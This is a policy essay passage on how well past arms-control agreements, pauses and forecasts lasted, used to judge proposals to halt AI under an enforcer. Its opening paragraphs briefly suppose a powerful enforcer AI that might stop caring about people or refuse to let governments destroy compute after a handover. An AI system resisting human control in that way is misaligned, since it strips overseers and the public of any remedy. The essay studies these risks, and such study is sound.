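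Some people think a small group with permanent control would still treat everyone else well. AI could make the world so rich that a ruler who cared only slightly about other people could give them all excellent lives at almost no cost. This is a good reason to expect that many possible rulers would not let people starve. But everyone else would still depend on the ruler's restraint and would have no remedy if the ruler, or the ruler's AI, stopped caring.

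Being able to remove an enforcer helps only if bad enforcers are much easier to remove than good ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that an enforcer has a 10% chance of turning out badly. If nobody can remove it, that is a 10% chance of permanent misrule. If people have a 5% chance each year of removing a bad enforcer, the misrule lasts 20 years on average. But if a good enforcer also has a 5% chance each year of losing its position, peace lasts only 20 years on average, and someone might build a superintelligence before a new enforcer takes over.

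A treaty could let the major powers end the enforcer's mandate by agreement. If all of them had to agree, the one that benefited most from the enforcer could keep it in place forever. If a majority were enough, an ambitious government could get rid of the enforcer by winning over only that majority. Requiring three quarters, for example, would reduce both dangers but not remove them.

Plan A is also only partly reversible. Davidson warns in the Forethought article that even before the handover, the compute built during the deal could speed up the next race if nobody destroyed it. This speedup would matter little if a race was already 99% likely to end in extinction, but a great deal if the risk was 10% and the extra compute raised it. After the handover, governments can destroy the compute only if the AI systems let them.

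People who want a long pause under an enforcer also worry about the opposite mistake, that the world might stay frozen because its rulers like things as they are. They suggest setting deadlines in advance, so that the enforcer might, for example, allow more powerful AI after 100 years and the first ships to other stars after 200, unless 80% of the population voted against it. Deadlines would put the burden on those who wanted to extend the pause. But a government that lost the vote could not make the enforcer respect the result, so the enforcer would have to remain willing to give up some of its control a century after anyone last tested its loyalty.

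## What past agreements and predictions show about judging in advance

The tests so far are for judging an arrangement before anyone has tried it. Governments and scientists have held back from dangerous technologies before, and the outcomes show how well the tests would have worked. Warnings are easy to find once you know what happened, so a weakness counts as visible beforehand only if people could have pointed to it at the time.

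| Restraint | Began | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended after 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970 | Still in force, with one departure |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | The United States left in 2002 |
| Asilomar pause on gene splicing | 1974 | Scientists replaced it with safety rules in 1975 |
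| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | Still in force, with every UN member state inside |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2015 | The United States left in 2018 |
| New START | 2011 | Expired in February 2026 |

### Restraint that came to pay

The Montreal Protocol comes closest to enforcing itself. Its members phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, because they destroy the ozone layer. The economist Scott Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the treaty bans members from trading in these chemicals with countries that stay outside. Members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was believable because the ban would also have helped members by keeping production from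 moving abroad. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to comply, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007.

Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out CFCs. As more countries joined, the market outside the treaty shrank until the rest had little choice but to join. India, which had planned to expand its CFC production, resisted at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country saves 10 by staying out but loses 25 times the share of the world market inside the treaty. It stays out when that share is 20%, because it loses only 5, and joins when the share is 60%, because it would lose 15 by staying out. The loss equals the saving at 40%, so the country is better off joining above that share.

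Anyone could have done this kind of calculation in 1987, because the trade clause was in the treaty's text. But Barrett warns that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. It also helped that the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a much weaker penalty. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could first demand a looser limit for that period. Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30% above its target, and in 2011 its government announced that it would leave the protocol.

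Some producers cheated on the Montreal Protocol too. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The six-year delay did limited harm because the ozone layer changes slowly.

### Weak points that anyone could read

The Biological Weapons Convention provides for no routine inspections, so anyone who read it in 1972 could see that cheats would probably not be caught. The Soviet Union joined, and at about the same time set up a secret biological weapons program that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the program, defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the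 program's existence in 1992.

The Soviet case is a reason to be less confident that whistleblowers will expose a secret AI project. If 20,000 people worked on the Soviet program in an average year (a rough guess), they worked about 300,000 person-years before a senior insider exposed it. The 1% yearly chance of reporting, invented earlier for illustration, would have produced 200 reports a year. Insiders in a free country would probably be more likely to report a secret project than those in the Soviet Union were.

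The Iran nuclear deal broke down after the United States left it. Iran had accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The US government estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying when President Trump withdrew in May 2018. By early 2023, a US official said Iran would need only about 12 days. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

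In March 2015, four months before the Iran nuclear deal was reached, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it. President Obama never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko finds that American agreements made as treaties last longer than those that presidents make on their own authority, apparently because the Senate's consent is politically hard to win. A president who wins it shows that support is broad. Senate approval doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last, though, since the United States withdrew in 2002 from the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

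### When the payoffs changed

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan to 315,000, with lower limits for France and Italy. All five wanted to save money, and Japan's leaders knew that American shipyards could outbuild theirs. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the other countries would have had time to respond to a breach.

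The Washington Naval Treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, and this weakness showed early, as navies soon competed in those instead. The change that ended the treaty was harder to foresee in 1922. Officers who resented Japan's smaller share gained power in Tokyo, and they cared more about being free to build ships than about saving money. An observer could at least have known when the treaty might end, because it allowed any party to leave at the end of 1936 with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934.

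The ABM Treaty required little restraint from either side at first, because the missile defenses of the time worked poorly and a rival could overwhelm them with cheaper warheads. The United States finished its one permitted site in 1975 and shut it down within months. After the Cold War, American leaders worried more about small arsenals such as North Korea's, which even limited defenses might stop. In December 2001, they gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the treaty. CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, counts this withdrawal as the first of three setbacks for US-Russian arms control, followed by the collapse of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) in 2019 and the end of New START.

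In 2000, inspectors could have found both powers in perfect compliance with the treaty and still have missed that one of them no longer wanted it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that people support the same agreement for different reasons and over different time horizons, and that its purpose can change while it is in force. Compliance reports should therefore also ask whether each party would sign the same agreement today.

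### Restraint that outlasted the forecasts

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. Inspections, export controls and the difficulty of making bomb material helped keep the number down, and so did alliances. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs but had American protection.

Some of the conditions for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) were visible beforehand. One of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) argues that the treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in America's lead.

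The NPT also survived a breach. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended that decision, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, but its neighbors did not follow. In 2004, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said that by some estimates 40 countries or more knew how to build a bomb, but most of them had stronger reasons not to build one. Some of those reasons depend on American promises of protection, so doubts about the promises would be a better warning that more countries might build bombs than a rise in technical skill would be.

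The Asilomar pause was much less demanding. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules.

People could see in advance that few laboratories could do the work, that governments funded most of them, and that everyone expected the wait to be short. But Berg's group only asked researchers to pause for about seven months. Even a pause with a 20% chance of collapsing each year (an invented figure) would have an 88% chance of lasting that long. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can stop briefly to write rules, but weak evidence that they could stop for decades.

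### New START's slow ending

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, ended after ample warning. The two governments stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. The treaty allowed only one five-year extension, which they agreed on in February 2021, two days before the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges in February 2023 but said it would stay within the main limits. "If it expires, it expires," President Trump told the *New York Times* in January 2026.

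New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, expired on February 5, 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) had warned that the two arsenals would have neither binding limits nor talks on new ones for the first time since the early 1970s. On November 19, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

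China's growing nuclear arsenal has also complicated arms control. Its stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and Trump wants any new deal to include China. But AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so China has less reason to accept limits.

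The end of the treaty also tests how much it restrained the two sides. If both keep roughly 1,550 warheads deployed for the next ten years without a treaty, their own interests were probably much of the reason they stayed within the limit before. If both quickly load more warheads onto existing missiles, the treaty mattered more.

### How long arms-control agreements last

Lippert (2025) argues in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* that critics underrate Europe's agreements on non-nuclear weapons, partly because people forget the ones that work. For example, hardly anyone discusses the 1920 treaty that keeps naval bases and fortifications off the Arctic islands of Spitsbergen. In an earlier article, Lippert scored 22 European agreements made since 1919, mainly by how long they lasted and whether the parties later fought. Thirteen were successes, five partial successes and four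 failures.

The four interwar agreements that only kept forces out of a particular place, such as the Turkish Straits, all count as successes, but none of the five peacetime agreements that capped the arsenals of rival great powers does. Limits on AI would resemble the caps, because they would cover what rivals own everywhere. Five cases is a small sample, and the three naval agreements broke down in the years before the same world war, so they are hardly independent. Lippert adds that some agreements may look successful only because they are new.

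Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, studied the 29 agreements out of 48 that entered into force. Budlong counted a treaty as surviving if another replaced it, so even SALT I, a five-year freeze on missile launchers agreed in 1972, counts as long-lived. Budlong found that agreements without verification tended to last longer, but did not conclude that inspections shorten an agreement's life. Governments probably insist on inspections when they most expect cheating, and such agreements would be fragile anyway.

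Four well-known caps on great-power weapons, the Washington, ABM, INF and New START treaties, were in force for about 13, 30, 31 and 15 years. That is four endings in 89 years, a rough failure rate of 4.5% a year. At that rate, a similar agreement would have about a 10% chance of lasting 50 years. This estimate rests on very few cases, all of which had already ended, but it is close to the 6% a year implied by the guess in Plan A.

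Skeptics would trust any such agreement less. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) argues that American officials have oversold arms control for a century and assumed that other states would comply or could be persuaded to. Lippert and Dodge can both be right, because an agreement may keep the peace while somebody cheats. Cheating matters more for an AI halt because one secret violation could be decisive, which the Soviet germ program never was.

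### Two forecasts that failed

In 1951, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in *The Atlantic* that "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, civilization would collapse into barbarism, or a single government would control all the major weapons. None of them had happened by 2000.

Russell's list of three outcomes was incomplete. In 1951, the bombs were carried by bombers at a few known airfields, and it was reasonable to think such a standoff could not last. From 1960, the United States had missiles on submarines that an enemy could not expect to find, and the Soviet Union later had them too. Each side could then retaliate after a first strike, which made a fourth outcome possible, and the armed rivals coexisted for decades. The argument that rivalry in AI must end in ruin or a single power should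 be checked for the same omission, because a technology that nobody has built yet may make another outcome possible.

Russell may still have been right that the danger was great. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year (an illustrative figure), the chance of avoiding one from 1951 to 2000 would have been 61%. For Russell to be 95% sure of one of the three outcomes by 2000, their combined chance would have had to be about 6% a year. The peaceful result is strong evidence against a 6% yearly chance but very weak evidence against a 1% chance.

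Most European generals before 1914 made a different mistake by expecting attackers to win quickly. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, and French doctrine favored all-out attack. About 27,000 French soldiers died on August 22, 1914.

Before the First World War, European generals had evidence that their plans to attack could fail. The Polish banker Jan Bloch had predicted in 1898 that entrenched soldiers would turn the next great war into a long stalemate. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, entrenched troops with machine guns killed attackers in huge numbers. European observers saw this, but they also saw that Japan had won, and many concluded that brave troops could win if their commanders accepted the losses. The generals focused on the victory and neglected the losses. They were also judging their own plans, and they had an interest in believing in attack because it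 made their armies more important.

Their forecast was worse than Russell's because it helped cause the war by making it seem dangerous to wait. Lieber doubts that such beliefs decided anything in 1914, but they at least gave the other governments less time to find a way to avoid war.

### Learning from a world that survived

The historical record is biased in two opposite ways. People forget agreements that worked without incident, so agreements look more fragile than they are. The past also looks safer than it was, because a failure that killed everyone would have left nobody to study it.

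An example with invented numbers shows the second problem. Suppose 1,000 worlds each have a 1% yearly risk of a nuclear war that kills everyone, and another 1,000 each have a risk of 0.1%. After the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, people would still be alive in about 443 of the first group and 922 of the second. Historians in all of these surviving worlds would find that humanity had survived, whether the yearly risk had been 1% or 0.1%.

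Philosophers disagree about what the historians should conclude. Some treat survival as ordinary evidence. About 68% of the surviving worlds are in the safer group, so historians who began with even odds should now be 68% confident that their world is in that group. Others argue that the historians should stay at 50%, because they could not have observed anything except survival. The first view seems better if the historians might never have existed. But the two views differ only modestly here, and even the first leaves a 32% chance that the historians' world is not in the safer group.

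Near misses are useful evidence because people survive to report them. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Historians can count such incidents and study what prevented disaster in each. If it was usually one person's good judgment, the system is weaker than its clean record suggests.

The parties also chose which agreements to make, and 19 of the 48 in Budlong's set never entered into force. Those that did were probably easier to keep, so their record may make a much more demanding proposal, such as a worldwide halt to AI, look more workable than it is.

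### Signs to watch before a failure

Most of the failures above took years to develop, and people could have measured the changes as they happened.

| Sign | What to measure | Reading that should change the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking response window | Time from the first forbidden step to a decisive lead, and time needed to detect it and respond | The first is shorter than the second, or soon will be |
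| More actors able to break out | How many states, companies and groups could take the step within a year | A newcomer would gain by taking it, and the agreement does not bind them |
| Rising monitoring costs | The cost of keeping the same chance of timely detection | The parties stop paying, or refuse the access inspectors need |
| Defenses left undeployed | The share of important targets that already have the defense | At the present pace, attackers will be ready first |
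| Emergency renewals | Days left at each renewal, length of the new term, and duties dropped | Each renewal is later, shorter or weaker than the last |

In the Iranian case, the response window shrank from about a year to 12 days in less than five years. For AI, governments could ask a trusted team to plan the same forbidden training run every year with the latest chips and algorithms, then hold a drill to time their own response. In Gan's example, cooperation fails once the window drops below about seven months.

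The number of capable actors can be misleading. The number of countries able to build nuclear weapons rose for decades under the NPT, but few of them built bombs. Meanwhile, the growth of China's arsenal alone made a two-party limit less attractive to Washington. Controls can also create new suppliers. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, within a year of tighter American export controls, the Chinese company SMIC was making the kind of chip they were meant to block. Observers should therefore count newcomers and estimate what each would gain.

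Monitoring is politically difficult as well as expensive. Inspections under New START stopped almost six years before the treaty expired, and Russia later withheld data while promising to respect the limits. A party that keeps its promise but stops proving it has made the promise easier to break later. One missed inspection may mean little, but a full year without inspections or an agreed substitute should lower confidence a great deal.

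Defenses can lapse because an agreement seems to make them unnecessary. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries ended routine vaccination. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet germ program, the Soviet Union was stockpiling smallpox by the ton in the 1980s. Ending vaccination was reasonable because the vaccine harmed some people, but keeping large stocks of it would have been a cheap precaution. In software, the growing backlog of reported but unpatched flaws is a similar measure of weakened defenses.

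Renewals can show whether the parties still want an agreement. The NPT had a first term of 25 years, according to UC San Diego's *Brief History of Arms Control Agreements*, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely at a scheduled conference. New START went from a ten-year term to a five-year extension, and then to a reported handshake agreement for six months. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes audible relief among arms-control advocates when the 2021 extension came through. Their relief suggests that the extension had been in doubt, unlike a stable convention such as driving on the right, which people expect to continue.

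Any of these signs can be a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of arrangements fail within five years, and that a sign appears before 80% of the failures but also in 20% of the arrangements that hold. Seeing the sign raises the chance of failure from 5% to 17%. A second sign of the same quality would raise it to 46% if the two were independent. But two signs can have the same cause. Faster chips, for example, could both shorten the response window and raise monitoring costs, and then the second sign would add little.

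### Two opposite errors

An observer can mistake a stable arrangement for a fragile one, as the generals did when they thought that waiting behind their defenses would lose the war. The result is an unnecessary race, war or powerful enforcer. Governments made the opposite mistake when they banned germ weapons without inspections. The danger in that case is being caught unprepared, which the world escaped because the Soviet Union never used its germ weapons on a large scale.

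How sure an observer should be before acting depends on what the action costs. Let a be the cost of acting when the arrangement was stable after all, and b the net harm that acting would prevent if it was fragile. Acting is worthwhile when the chance of fragility is more than

a/(a + b).

| Action | a | b | Act if the chance of fragility is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inspections and stockpiles | 2 | 50 | 4% |
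| Restarting the race | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Preventive war | 300 | 20 | 94% |

The values are invented. The race and the war have lower benefits because both would do great harm even if the arrangement was about to fail. Two people who put the chance of fragility at 10% and 50% would disagree widely about the forecast, but on these values both should fund the extra inspections and refuse to restart the race. The inspections are also the easiest of the three responses to undo if they prove unnecessary.
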